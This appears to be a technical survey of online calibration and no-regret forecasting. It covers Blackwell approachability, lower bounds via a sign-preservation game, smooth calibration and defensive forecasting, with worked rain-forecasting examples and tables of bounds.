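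With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, no round's payoff vector is longer than $\sqrt{k}$. The target contains every positive multiple of each of its points, so the proof also works for totals, with $\sqrt{k}$ in place of Ω, and total regret is at most $\sqrt{kT}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 316, close to the exponential weights bound of 303. For 1,000 actions and the same number of rounds, it is 3,162, while the exponential weights bound is about 526. Much of the difference comes from how the two methods measure distance. Perchet shows that a version of approachability that uses the largest coordinate instead of straight-line distance generalises exponential weights.

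### Calibration as a target

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and lets the forecaster announce only their midpoints. With m = 10, the forecast 0.35 stands for the interval from 0.3 to 0.4.

For each forecast value, Foster splits the gap between the number of wet days and the sum of the forecasts into two coordinates. The excess is how far the number of wet days rises above what the top of the interval would predict, and the deficit is how far it falls below what the bottom would predict. If 26 of the 50 days with a forecast of 0.35 are wet, and the top of the interval is 0.4, the excess is 26 − 50 × 0.4 = 6. The payoff vector has 2m coordinates, and the target is again the non-positive orthant.

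The forecasting rule has two cases:

- If some value's record lies within its interval, so that neither its excess nor its deficit is positive, announce that value. A value that the forecaster has never used qualifies.
- Otherwise, find two neighbouring values such that the lower one has an excess and the upper one has a deficit, and choose between them at random.

Such a pair always exists in the second case. The lowest value can't have a deficit and the highest can't have an excess, because the frequency of rain is always between 0 and 1. So some value with an excess must be directly below a value with a deficit.

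Suppose 0.35 has an excess of 6 and 0.45 has a deficit of 2. The forecaster announces 0.45 with probability 6/8 and 0.35 with probability 2/8. If it rains, the excess at 0.35 grows by 0.6 with probability 1/4, and the deficit at 0.45 shrinks by 0.6 with probability 3/4. Multiplying each change by its probability and by the current excess or deficit gives 0.9 in both cases, so the two effects cancel, as they also do on a dry day. Foster's formula pairs the wrong neighbours, apparently because of a misprint, which *Statistical calibration* (Carvajal, 2009) corrects. Foster remarks that randomising between two values this close only hides the last digit of the forecast.

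Foster gives no rate, but Blackwell's argument supplies one:

- Each day changes two coordinates by at most 1 each, so a payoff vector is no longer than $\sqrt{2}$. After T days, the positive totals form a vector with an expected length of at most $\sqrt{2T}$.
- Calibration error adds these totals up, and a list of m numbers with length L has a sum of at most $\sqrt{m}\,L$. At most one of the two totals for each value is positive, so the sum is at most $\sqrt{2mT}$.
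- An excess or deficit starts at the edge of an interval, which is 1/(2m) away from the forecast. Over T days this adds at most T/(2m).

The expected calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{2mT} + T/(2m)$. A finer grid reduces the rounding error, but it leaves fewer days on which to correct each value. For a million days:

| Grid values m | $\sqrt{2mT}$ | T/(2m) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
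| 10 | 4,472 | 50,000 | 54,472 |
| 100 | 14,142 | 5,000 | 19,142 |
| 1,000 | 44,721 | 500 | 45,221 |

Ignoring constants, the two terms $\sqrt{mT}$ and $T/m$ are equal when $m^{3/2} = T^{1/2}$, so the best grid has about $T^{1/3}$ values. Each term is then $T^{2/3}$, which is the classical rate, and Zhang derives it the same way. With the same hundred values, Hart's argument gives an error bound of 10,000, roughly half the bound for the explicit procedure.

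### Building each guarantee from the other

Calibration and no regret are thus the same kind of long-run guarantee with different payoff vectors. In the regret game, each coordinate measures what the agent would have gained by always playing one particular action. In Foster's game, each coordinate measures what a bettor would have won by always buying, or always selling, a rain ticket whenever the forecaster announces a particular value, at a price slightly worse than that value. In both games, the learner keeps the average gain from each of finitely many fixed strategies at zero or less in the limit, with convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

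Abernethy and colleagues proved that approachability is not strictly more powerful than regret minimisation, as many researchers had believed, by showing how to turn any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for the other. Their version of regret minimisation is online linear optimisation, in which a learner picks a point from a bounded convex set K in each round and then incurs a loss that is linear in that point. Choosing the probabilities with which to play k actions is a special case.

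To approach S with a no-regret learner, the player lets the learner choose a direction pointing away from S in each round, then plays the action that forces the half-space for that direction. The learner's score is the payoff's component along its chosen direction, which forcing keeps at or below zero. The distance from S is essentially the average score of the best fixed direction in hindsight, and that direction's total score can't exceed the learner's regret because the learner's own total is at most zero. The distance is therefore at most (1 + ‖S‖) times the regret divided by T, where ‖S‖ is the greatest distance of any point of S from the origin. Conversely, an approachability algorithm gives a learner whose regret per round is at most (1 + ‖K‖) times the distance.

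Calibration illustrates the first conversion. For each forecast value, an imaginary bettor holds a stake between −1 and 1 in tickets that pay 1 if it rains, buying when the stake is positive and selling when it is negative. A no-regret learner adjusts these stakes after each round. The forecaster knows the stakes and looks for two neighbouring values where the bettor buys at the lower and sells at the higher. If the bettor buys half a ticket at 0.3 and sells a whole one at 0.4, the forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 2/3 and 0.4 with probability 1/3. The bettor's expected winnings are then 0.033 whether or not it rains.

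With a spacing of 1/m between values, the bettor's expected winnings are at most 1/(2m) a round. If the bettor sells at 0 or buys at 1, the forecaster announces that value and the bettor cannot win. Calibration error is what the best fixed stakes would have won, so it exceeds the bettor's winnings by no more than the bettor's regret. That regret is of order $\sqrt{mT}$, and choosing m to balance the two terms again gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$. The forecaster can find the right pair of values by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about seven steps a round with a hundred values. Abernethy and colleagues present this as the first efficient algorithm for calibration.

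Shie Mannor and Gilles Stoltz independently found a similar approachability proof of calibration at about the same time. Perchet refined and generalised their results and showed, conversely, that suitably general forms of calibration and regret minimisation each yield strategies for approaching convex sets. The argument from calibration is easiest to see when the adversary has two moves. The player makes calibrated forecasts of the adversary's next move and plays the reply that would put the expected payoff in S if the forecast were the true probability. On the rounds with a given forecast, the frequencies of the adversary's moves match the forecast in the long run, so the average payoff on those rounds approaches S. The overall average does too, because S is convex.

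These equivalences concern what algorithms can achieve, and the problems themselves still differ. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) notes that an approachability problem does not always have the form of a regret problem, even though a regret algorithm can solve it. A guarantee that the distance vanishes also does not show the fastest rate at which it can vanish, which *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines.

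## How fast calibration error can be driven down

Approachability keeps calibration error to order $T^{2/3}$. That rate was already implicit in Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper, and for two decades nobody improved on it or proved a lower bound above order $\sqrt{T}$. The $\sqrt{T}$ bound comes from an adversary who tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether it rains. If the forecaster always says 0.5, the number of wet days typically differs from $T/2$ by order $\sqrt{T}$. For a million days, ignoring constants, these bounds put the best achievable error between 1,000 and 10,000.

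### Why honest forecasting is not the benchmark

Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, explain why the obvious adversary fails to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$. Suppose it divides a million days into 100 stretches of 10,000 days, with a 0.01 chance of rain in the first stretch, 0.02 in the second, and so on. If a forecaster announces the true chance every day, the random gaps between predicted and actual rainy days in each stretch add up to about 3,100. But a forecaster that says 0.505, the average chance, every day has an expected error of only about 330, because it uses a single value and the random gaps in different stretches partly cancel.

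A forecaster can also cover up past mistakes. Suppose it said 0.5 on 300 days and 160 of them were wet, 10 more than the 150 its forecasts implied. If the next 20 days are certain to be dry, it can still say 0.5 on each of them. Each day shrinks the gap by 0.5, so after 20 days the gap is zero.

Qiao and Valiant found a way to counter each trick. Against the forecaster that always says 0.505, the adversary can stop after 25 stretches and make every later day dry. By then the forecasts add up to 126,250 wet days, but only about 32,500 have occurred, and dry days cannot shrink that gap. In general, the total error is made up of excesses (more rain than forecast) and shortfalls, and one of the two is at least half of the total. By repeating a single outcome for the rest of the run, the adversary can keep the larger one from shrinking, and so preserve at least half of the largest error the forecaster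 ever reaches.

The adversary prevents cover-ups by changing the chance of rain. If it rained more often than forecast at 0.5, the adversary moves the chance to 0.75, where forecasting 0.5 would only widen the gap. It then moves to 0.625 or 0.875, depending on the next gap, and so on. Each move halves the range of chances that protect all the earlier gaps. After about 20 moves the range is narrower than a millionth, and the forecaster can use one value for the rest of the run with almost no added error. Twenty protected gaps force barely more error than a fair coin does, so the adversary needs many more stretches and has to let the forecaster repair some of the gaps. Finding how many gaps it can protect reduces to a question about a board game.

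### The sign-preservation game

The game has a row of n empty cells and two players, a pointer and a labeller. In each round:

1. The pointer picks an empty cell, or ends the game.
2. The labeller may remove any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right.
3. The labeller puts a plus or a minus in the cell.

The pointer wants as many signs as possible on the board at the end, and the labeller wants as few as possible. In Qiao and Valiant's original game the pointer could use each cell only once. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, by Yuval Dagan and colleagues, introduced the version "with reuse", in which the pointer may return to a cell that the labeller has emptied. Here are four rounds on four cells, with a dot for an empty cell:

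| Round | Pointer picks | Labeller removes | Labeller places | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2 | nothing | + | · + · · |
| 2 | cell 3 | nothing | − | · + − · |
| 3 | cell 4 | the minus in cell 3 | + | · + · + |
| 4 | cell 3 | the plus in cell 4 | − | · + − · |

The labeller has placed four signs, and two remain. If the labeller had put a plus in cell 3 in round 2, the pointer could have moved to cell 4 and kept three signs.

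In forecasting terms, the cells are chances of rain of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each round is a long stretch of days with the chosen chance. A plus means that it rained more often than forecast at that value, a minus means that it rained less often, and a sign that survives marks a gap the forecaster never had a chance to cancel. In round 3 the chance of rain is 0.8, so the forecaster can say 0.6 on some of those days and let the extra rain make up the shortfall at 0.6. This is why the labeller removes the minus. The plus at 0.4 survives because the chance of rain never falls below 0.4 again, and forecasting 0.4 on wetter days would only add to the excess.

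With a million days, 100 cells and 100 rounds, each stretch lasts 10,000 days, and chance alone produces a gap of order 100. Announcing the value of a neighbouring cell, 0.01 away, also produces an error of about 100 over the stretch. If all 100 signs survived, the total error would be of order 10,000, which is $T^{2/3}$. The actual total depends on how many signs a good labeller must leave.

Qiao and Valiant's pointer starts from the halving strategy, which always picks the middle of the range that is still safe. On 255 cells, all eight signs survive after eight rounds. Nesting such boards inside one another lets the pointer keep at least $4.5^k$ signs after $8^k$ rounds on $255^k$ cells. About $s^{0.72}$ signs thus survive after $s$ rounds, and each contributes a gap of order $\sqrt{T/s}$, for a total of order $\sqrt{T}\,s^{0.22}$. The cells must not become too narrow, which limits $s$,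 and the best choice of $s$ gives a lower bound of order $T^{0.528}$. This was the first improvement on the order $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound from fair coin flips.

### A theorem in both directions

Dagan and colleagues proved that the game also determines whether a forecaster can beat $T^{2/3}$. Let opt(n, s) be the number of signs left after at most s rounds on n cells when both players play optimally.

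- If opt(n, n) is at most of order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some ε > 0, a forecaster can keep the expected calibration error to order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.
- If opt(n, $n^\alpha$) is at least of order $n^\beta$, an adversary can force an error of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

With α = β = 1 the adversary's bound would be $T^{2/3}$, and the old rate would have been optimal.

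The forecaster's half of the theorem works because a forecaster can choose its signs, as the labeller does. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.40 for 10,000 days. A forecaster that always says 0.39 expects 100 more rainy days than it forecast, a plus, and one that always says 0.41 expects 100 fewer, a minus. The forecaster follows a good labelling strategy so that it can later cancel many of these gaps. The proof first assumes that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain, then uses the minimax theorem to remove that assumption, as in Hart's proof.

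It remained to find a labeller that leaves fewer than order n signs. One that always places a plus fails completely, since the pointer can pick the cells from left to right and keep them all. Dagan and colleagues build their labeller recursively, with one copy of the strategy for each half of the board. Suppose each copy leaves at most $(n/2)^\alpha s^\beta$ signs of each type after s rounds. If the pointer divides t rounds equally between the halves, together they leave up to

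$$2\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{t}{2}\right)^{\beta} = 2^{1-\alpha-\beta}\,n^\alpha t^\beta.$$

The labeller needs α + β < 1, but then the factor $2^{1-\alpha-\beta}$ is greater than 1 and the induction fails. It therefore has to save a constant fraction of the signs, and how it does so depends on the pointer:

- If the pointer picks one half at least twice as often as the other, the bound is already smaller, because $s^\beta$ rises ever more slowly and an unequal split gives a lower sum.
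- If the pointer keeps switching between the halves, every pick on the left removes all pluses on the right, and every pick on the right removes all minuses on the left.
- If the pointer works on the left and then moves to the right for good, the labeller removes the left half's minuses but is stuck with its pluses. It compensates by placing minuses more often on the right, which it can afford because the left half has none.

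The labeller can't know that a move is permanent, so it guesses how long the pointer will stay and restarts with a larger guess whenever it is wrong.

This strategy implies that opt(n, n) is at most of order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, so a forecaster can beat $T^{2/3}$, but the proof does not give a value for ε. Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound to order $T^{0.54389}$, against an oblivious adversary, which fixes the whole sequence of outcomes in advance. Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to watch the forecaster to choose the next chance of rain and to decide when to stop, although they conjectured that random choices would suffice.

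### An algorithm and an explicit exponent

The minimax step shows that such a forecaster exists but not how to run it, which Zhang's polynomial-time algorithm does. Each day the algorithm estimates the chance of rain and passes its estimate to the labelling procedure as if it were the true chance. A second layer, modelled on Blackwell's theorem, keeps the difference between these estimates and the actual outcomes small. It can do so because the labelling procedure uses few distinct forecast values, which leaves few running totals to control.

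Dai and Fishelson supplied the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288. They simplified the labeller from four phases to two, which made it feasible to search for good parameters by computer and verify them rigorously. Their labeller leaves at most order $n^{0.0083}t^{0.9575}$ signs after t rounds, or about $n^{0.966}$ when t = n. If ε is the amount by which the two exponents together fall short of 1, the calibration error is of order

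$$T^{(2+\varepsilon)/(3+2\varepsilon)}.$$

Here ε is about 0.034, so the improvement is important in theory but negligible in practice. Ignoring constants, the new bound falls to half the classical one only when T reaches about $10^{81}$.

A better labeller would lower the exponent, but not below 0.6, because ε in the formula is always less than 1. Closing the gap with 0.54389 will require a stronger adversary or a different way of converting signs into forecasts.

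### Treating nearby forecasts as the same

Calibration error is also a fragile measure, because it groups days together only when their forecasts are exactly equal. If it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, a forecaster who predicts 0.5 every day has an error of 0. Adding a different number to each forecast, none larger than a billionth, would go unnoticed by anyone using the forecasts, but it raises the error to about 500.

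Two more robust measures remove this jump. Smooth calibration error is

$$\sup_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)(y_t - p_t),$$

where f ranges over the functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] that never change by more than their input does. In betting terms, f(p) is the number of rain tickets that a bettor buys when the forecast is p, with negative numbers for sales. Ordinary calibration error lets the bettor buy at one forecast and sell at the next, however close together they are. Smooth calibration error requires similar stakes at similar forecasts. In the example, a bettor who must treat all 1,000 days almost identically wins less than two millionths of a ticket.

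Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts, made after the fact, that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is never more than ordinary calibration error, because changing every forecast in each group to the group's observed frequency calibrates them with a total change equal to that error, though a smaller change may be enough.

In the ten-day table of forecasts earlier, the forecaster said 0.5 on two days, both wet, and 0.8 on three days, two of them wet. The calibration error was 1.4. Changing the two forecasts of 0.5 to 0.8 moves them by a total of 0.6, and it rains on four of the five days that now have a forecast of 0.8. The calibration distance is therefore at most 0.6. The smooth calibration error is 0.72, because a bettor who buys one ticket on each 0.5 day must buy at least 0.7 of a ticket on each 0.8 day. The bettor wins 1.0 on the 0.5 days and loses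 at least 0.28 on the 0.8 days.

Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, introduced calibration distance for sequential forecasts. They showed that it is at least half the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error plus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. They then used a minimax argument like Hart's to prove that a forecaster can keep both to order $\sqrt{T}$, although finding this forecaster would require solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in $T$.

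### A simple forecaster with small calibration distance

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues replaced that game with a short deterministic rule in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024). To forecast a million days, the forecaster chooses from the values 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Alongside its real forecasts, it keeps a second record, which it fills in only after seeing each day's weather.

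- Each morning it finds two neighbouring values such that, in the shadow record, there is no shortfall of rain at the lower value and no excess at the upper one. Such a pair always exists. The forecaster announces either value.
- In the evening it enters the upper value in the shadow record if the day was wet, and the lower value if it was dry.

A wet day thus goes to a value with no excess, and a dry day to a value with no shortfall, so no gap in the shadow record exceeds 1. With 1,001 values, the calibration error of the shadow record is at most 1,001. The real forecasts differ from the shadow ones by at most 0.001 a day, or 1,000 in total. The calibration distance of the real forecasts is therefore at most 2,001, or $2\sqrt{T}+1$ in general, whatever the weather.

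Because this forecaster is deterministic, the adversary can still push its ordinary calibration error to at least 500,000 by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The forecasts then cluster around 0.5, and it always rains after those just below 0.5 and never after those just above. Merging these values would make the record calibrated while changing the forecasts only slightly.

### Why smooth error cannot fall below order √T

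Qiao and Zheng found that a fair coin does not force an error of order $\sqrt{T}$ under the smooth measures, so it cannot show that this rate is the best possible. A forecaster that knows the coin is fair can start at 0.5 and then move its forecasts slightly up or down to offset its accumulated error. Because the smooth measures let errors at nearby values cancel, its calibration distance is only of order $(\log T)^{3/2}$. An adversary can force a distance of order $T^{1/3}$ by stopping the coin at a well-chosen moment and repeating one outcome from then on, but this still left a gap between the lower bound and the $\sqrt{T}$ upper bound.

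*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, by Kaixuan Ji and Quanquan Gu, closed the gap with an adversary that changes the coin. Let S be the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. A bettor who buys one ticket every day wins exactly S, so the smooth calibration error is at least the absolute value of S. The adversary sets the chance of rain to

$$\frac12 + \frac{S}{4r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{3}.$$

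If S ever reaches r or −r, the adversary repeats whichever outcome keeps it there. For a million days, r is about 333.

A forecaster that announces the true chance lets S drift like a random walk, and S has a constant probability of reaching r. To pull S back, the forecaster must announce more than the true chance when S is positive. A bettor who buys ½ − p tickets at price p, and so sells tickets when p is above ½, profits from this. Suppose the forecaster adds 0.01 to the true chance:

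- If the coin is fair, the forecast is 0.51. The bettor sells 0.01 of a ticket at 0.01 above its true value and expects to win 0.0001 a day.
- If S is 100, Ji and Gu's adversary has set the chance to 0.575, so the forecast is 0.585. The bettor sells 0.085 of a ticket and expects to win 0.00085 a day.

Corrections that cause almost no loss against a fair coin thus cause large losses against this adversary. The forecaster must either let S reach the threshold or lose to the bettor, and Ji and Gu prove that the forecaster's expected smooth calibration error is at least $(9/155)\sqrt{T}$. The same bound holds for an oblivious adversary, which simulates the game beforehand against the forecaster's average prediction.

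The order $\sqrt{T}$ is therefore settled for smooth calibration error and calibration distance. The constants are not: for a million days, the proven bounds on the best achievable smooth calibration error are 58 and about 4,000. Ignoring constants, the rates compare as follows:

| Quantity | Rate | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, classical guarantee | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Calibration error, best guarantee | $T^{0.6629}$ | 9,500 |
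| Calibration error, best lower bound | $T^{0.5439}$ | 1,830 |
| Smooth calibration error and calibration distance, optimal rate | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |

### Forecasts with many outcomes

So far each day has had two possible outcomes. With d outcomes, a forecast is a list of d probabilities that add up to 1. To measure calibration, we compare each distinct list with the outcome frequencies on the days it was forecast, and add up the differences.

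The number of possible lists of probabilities grows quickly with the number of outcomes, $d$. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 lists for two outcomes, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. A forecaster that corrects each list separately needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ rounds, up to a constant in the exponent, to reduce its average error to $\varepsilon$.

Some researchers conjectured that this exponential growth was unavoidable. Peng (2025) refuted the conjecture in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* with a forecaster that does not use a grid. It divides the run into blocks, those blocks into shorter blocks, and so on through about $\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ levels. Each day it picks a level at random and announces the frequencies seen so far in the current block at that level.

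The proof uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and lies between 0 and ln d. If the frequencies so far in a block predict the next outcomes poorly, the shorter blocks inside it must differ from one another, and so have lower entropy on average than the whole block. Entropy can fall by at most ln d in total, so the average fall from one level of blocks to the next is small, and so is the average error. For any fixed ε, this forecaster needs a number of rounds polynomial in d.

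Peng also proved a lower bound of about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This rules out any guarantee that is a polynomial in $d$ times $T^{1-\delta}$, with the same $\delta > 0$ for every $d$, such as $d^5\,T^{0.99}$. For two outcomes, by contrast, $T^{2/3}$ is easy to achieve.

Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of rounds to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ with an even simpler procedure. Each evening the forecaster computes and stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weight 1 for the latest, 1/3 for the one before, then 1/5 and so on. The next day it announces one of its stored averages, drawn at random with probabilities that decline with age in the same proportions. After a wet, a dry and a wet day, the stored averages are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.78, and it announces them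 with probabilities 0.13, 0.22 and 0.65. The procedure needs no grid, and the forecaster does not have to fix the horizon or the target accuracy in advance.

The same bound holds for a forecaster that predicts d separate events at once, such as rain in each of d cities, for which all earlier guarantees were exponential in d. For an average error of 0.1 on a single event with d outcomes, and with every unspecified constant set to 1, the number of rounds that suffices is:

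| Outcomes | Grid, $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ | Peng, $d^{\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2}$ | Fishelson and Mohri, $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{230}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | $10^{460}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{1000}$ | $10^{690}$ | $10^{30}$ |

The unspecified constants are in the exponents, so a constant of 2 would turn $10^{20}$ into $10^{40}$. The table is a guide to how the bounds grow, and none of them is small enough to be useful in practice. Fishelson and Mohri give the example of forecasting the next token of a text, where d is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives about $10^{47}$ rounds.

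These are worst-case figures. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) gives better rates when the true probabilities vary in only a few dimensions, however many outcomes there are.

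## Forecasting so that no bettor profits

The guarantees so far limit a bettor's average daily winnings in the long run. A forecaster that knows how the bettor will respond to each possible forecast can stop the bettor from winning anything. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives a short proof of this within a theory that defines probability through betting.

### Probability as a betting game

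Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out this game-theoretic probability in 2001, building on Jean Ville's work of 1939. Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality play the following game every day:

1. Reality may reveal some information, such as the season.
2. Forecaster announces a probability of rain, p.
3. Skeptic chooses a stake s, the number of rain tickets it buys at price p. A negative stake is a sale.
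4. Reality decides the weather, and Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p), where y is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one.

Reality is another name for the adversary. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and may not choose a stake that could put it in debt. For example, it can buy at most four tickets with that capital if each costs 0.25.

An event counts as improbable if Skeptic has a strategy that would make Skeptic rich if the event happened. Suppose Forecaster forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain every day and Skeptic always spends its whole capital on rain tickets. Each wet day doubles the capital, and the first dry day reduces it to zero. Ten wet days in a row turn a capital of 1 into 1,024, and the ordinary probability of ten wet days in a row is 1/1,024.

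This match holds in general. If the forecasts come from a single probability distribution, an inequality proved by Joseph Doob implies that the chance of Skeptic ever multiplying its capital by C is at most 1/C. Ville proved the converse, that for any event with probability below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that takes its capital above 1/ε whenever the event happens. Skeptic's capital therefore measures the evidence against the forecasts.

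A Dutch book is the special case in which the capital grows whatever the weather. Skeptic can't make one here, because Forecaster trades in both directions at one price between 0 and 1. But Skeptic can still exploit the forecaster who always says 0.90 in a town where it rains on half the days. If Skeptic starts with one unit of capital and each day sells half a ticket for every unit it holds, its capital grows by 45 per cent on each dry day and shrinks by 5 per cent on each wet one. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, it has about 9 million units. If it had rained on all 100 days, Skeptic would have lost almost all of its original unit, but never more than that.

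Laws of probability become statements about what Skeptic can do. Suppose it buys ε tickets per unit of capital every day, so that each day multiplies its capital by 1 + ε(y − p). Since ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² when t is between −0.5 and 0.5, a capital that never exceeds C implies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n}+\varepsilon .$$

With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, if Skeptic's capital never passes 100, the frequency of rain over 100,000 days can exceed the average forecast by at most 0.015. This is a version of the law of large numbers, and it makes no assumption about how Reality chooses the weather.

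### The lemma

Now suppose that Skeptic has to move first. Before each forecast, it announces a function s(p) that gives its stake for every forecast Forecaster might make, and the function must be continuous. Forecaster replies as follows:

- If s(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. Skeptic then makes no bet.
- If s is positive everywhere, announce 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can never pay more than 1.
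- If s is negative everywhere, announce 0. Skeptic gives its tickets away.

A continuous function on an interval cannot change sign without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. Skeptic's capital therefore never rises, even if Reality sees the forecast before choosing the weather, and even if Skeptic may go into debt. Forecaster can locate the zero to within a thousandth by halving the interval ten times.

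The following example runs for three rounds against a Skeptic who bets that past errors will recur. For each earlier day $i$, Skeptic multiplies that day's error, $y_i - p_i$, by $1 - |p - p_i|$, which is larger the closer today's forecast $p$ is to $p_i$. The stake is the sum of these products.

| Day | Stake s(p) | Forecast | Weather | Skeptic's gain | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for every p | 0.5 (any will do) | wet | 0 | 1 |
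| 2 | between 0.25 and 0.5 for every p | 1 | dry | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | positive below 0.5, negative above | 0.5 | wet or dry | 0 | 0.75 |

After the wet first day, Skeptic wants to buy tickets at any price, so Forecaster announces the highest price, 1. If that day had been dry, Skeptic would have wanted to sell at any price, and Forecaster would have announced 0. By the third day, the two surprises, +0.5 at a forecast of 0.5 and −1 at a forecast of 1, push Skeptic's bet in opposite directions and balance at a price of 0.5.

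### One bettor made of many

Skeptic can represent any number of bettors by dividing its capital among accounts, each with its own strategy, and announcing the sum of their stakes. If 1,000 accounts start with 0.001 each and none goes into debt, then forecasts that keep the total from exceeding 1 also prevent any account from multiplying its money by more than 1,000.

To get calibrated forecasts, Vovk and colleagues give each account a small range of forecasts, such as those near 0.3. The account bets a fraction ε of its capital when the forecast is 0.3, and the fraction falls continuously to zero as the forecast moves away. A second account makes the opposite bets. If the forecast is near 0.3 on m days, the law of large numbers above, applied to those days only, shows that the average gap between forecast and frequency is at most about ln C/(εm) + ε. With C = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and m = 10,000,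 this is 0.064.

Accounts can also use the information that Reality reveals. In the town where it rains only on odd days, an account that buys on those days would soon make a large profit against a constant forecast of 0.5. Meteorologists and statisticians use the term "resolution" for the ability to tell such days apart.

Keeping track of thousands of accounts is cumbersome. Vovk and colleagues show that, as the stakes become very small and the ranges cover the whole interval densely, the sum simplifies to

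$$s_n(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}k(p,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where k, known as a kernel, measures how similar two forecasts are. The Skeptic in the three-round example used the kernel $1-|p-p_i|$. With information $x$, the kernel compares the pairs $(p,x)$ and $(p_i,x_i)$. They call the resulting forecaster K29, after Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers.

One simulation ran K29 on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the tosses, its forecasts were almost identical to those of the (r + 1)/(n + 2) rule that Dawid described. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, whereas the other rule would still be forecasting about 0.25 after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose but slowed around 0.5.

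### A bound for every horizon

Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* adds the term $\tfrac12 k(p,p)(1-2p)$ to Skeptic's stake, which pulls the forecast towards 0.5. In the three-round example, the forecasts become 0.50, 0.83 and 0.46. The proof of his bound is easiest to follow when k is 1 everywhere, so that all days count as similar. Skeptic's stake is then G + ½ − p, where G is the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts so far.

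- Skeptic gains G(y − p) + (½ − p)(y − p) on the day.
- Because y is 0 or 1, (y − p)² equals p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p). The day's gain is therefore the increase in ½G² minus ½p(1 − p).
- Over N days the gains add up to ½G² − ½Σp(1 − p). The lemma keeps this total at or below zero, so |G| is at most $\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}$, which is at most ½√N.

After a million days, the total number of wet days is within 500 of the sum of the forecasts, whatever the weather does.

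For a general kernel, G becomes a list of gaps, and the same algebra applies. Let f(p, x) be the number of tickets a bettor buys at forecast p with information x. For every f in the class of functions that the kernel defines,

$$\Big|\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-p_n)f(p_n,x_n)\Big|\le \frac{c}{2}\,\|f\|\,\sqrt N,$$

where c² is the largest value of k when both its arguments are the same, and ‖f‖ measures the size of f. One kernel that Vovk uses, for bettors who look only at the forecast, has c² = 4/3 and

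$$\|f\|^2=\Big(\int_0^1 f\Big)^2+\int_0^1 (f')^2.$$

The bettors in the definition of smooth calibration error have stakes between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most 1, so ‖f‖ is at most √2. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.82√N, or 816 for a million days. This improves on the bound of about 4,000 from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' forecaster.

A bettor whose stake changes more abruptly with the forecast has a larger ‖f‖. For example, a bettor might buy a full ticket at forecasts from 0.66 to 0.74, none below 0.64 or above 0.76, and a linearly changing fraction in between. It can win at most 5,774 over a million days. If 100,000 of those days have forecasts in the full-ticket range and few have forecasts in the ranges where the stake changes, the frequency of rain on the 100,000 days exceeds their average forecast by at most about 0.06. As the ranges where the stake changes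 get narrower, ‖f‖ grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Vovk's forecaster keeps the winnings of every f in the class to at most $\|f\|\sqrt{\sum p_n(1-p_n)k_n}$, where $k_n$ is the kernel's value for day n paired with itself. Vovk also proves that no forecaster can guarantee a smaller limit for the whole class, because Reality can always choose the weather so that, after each round, some f has won at least this much.

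### What continuity excludes

No deterministic forecaster can achieve ordinary calibration against an adversary that makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. A bettor can profit from this by buying one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling one when it is 0.5 or higher. The bettor's stake jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero, so every forecast exposes Forecaster to a loss.

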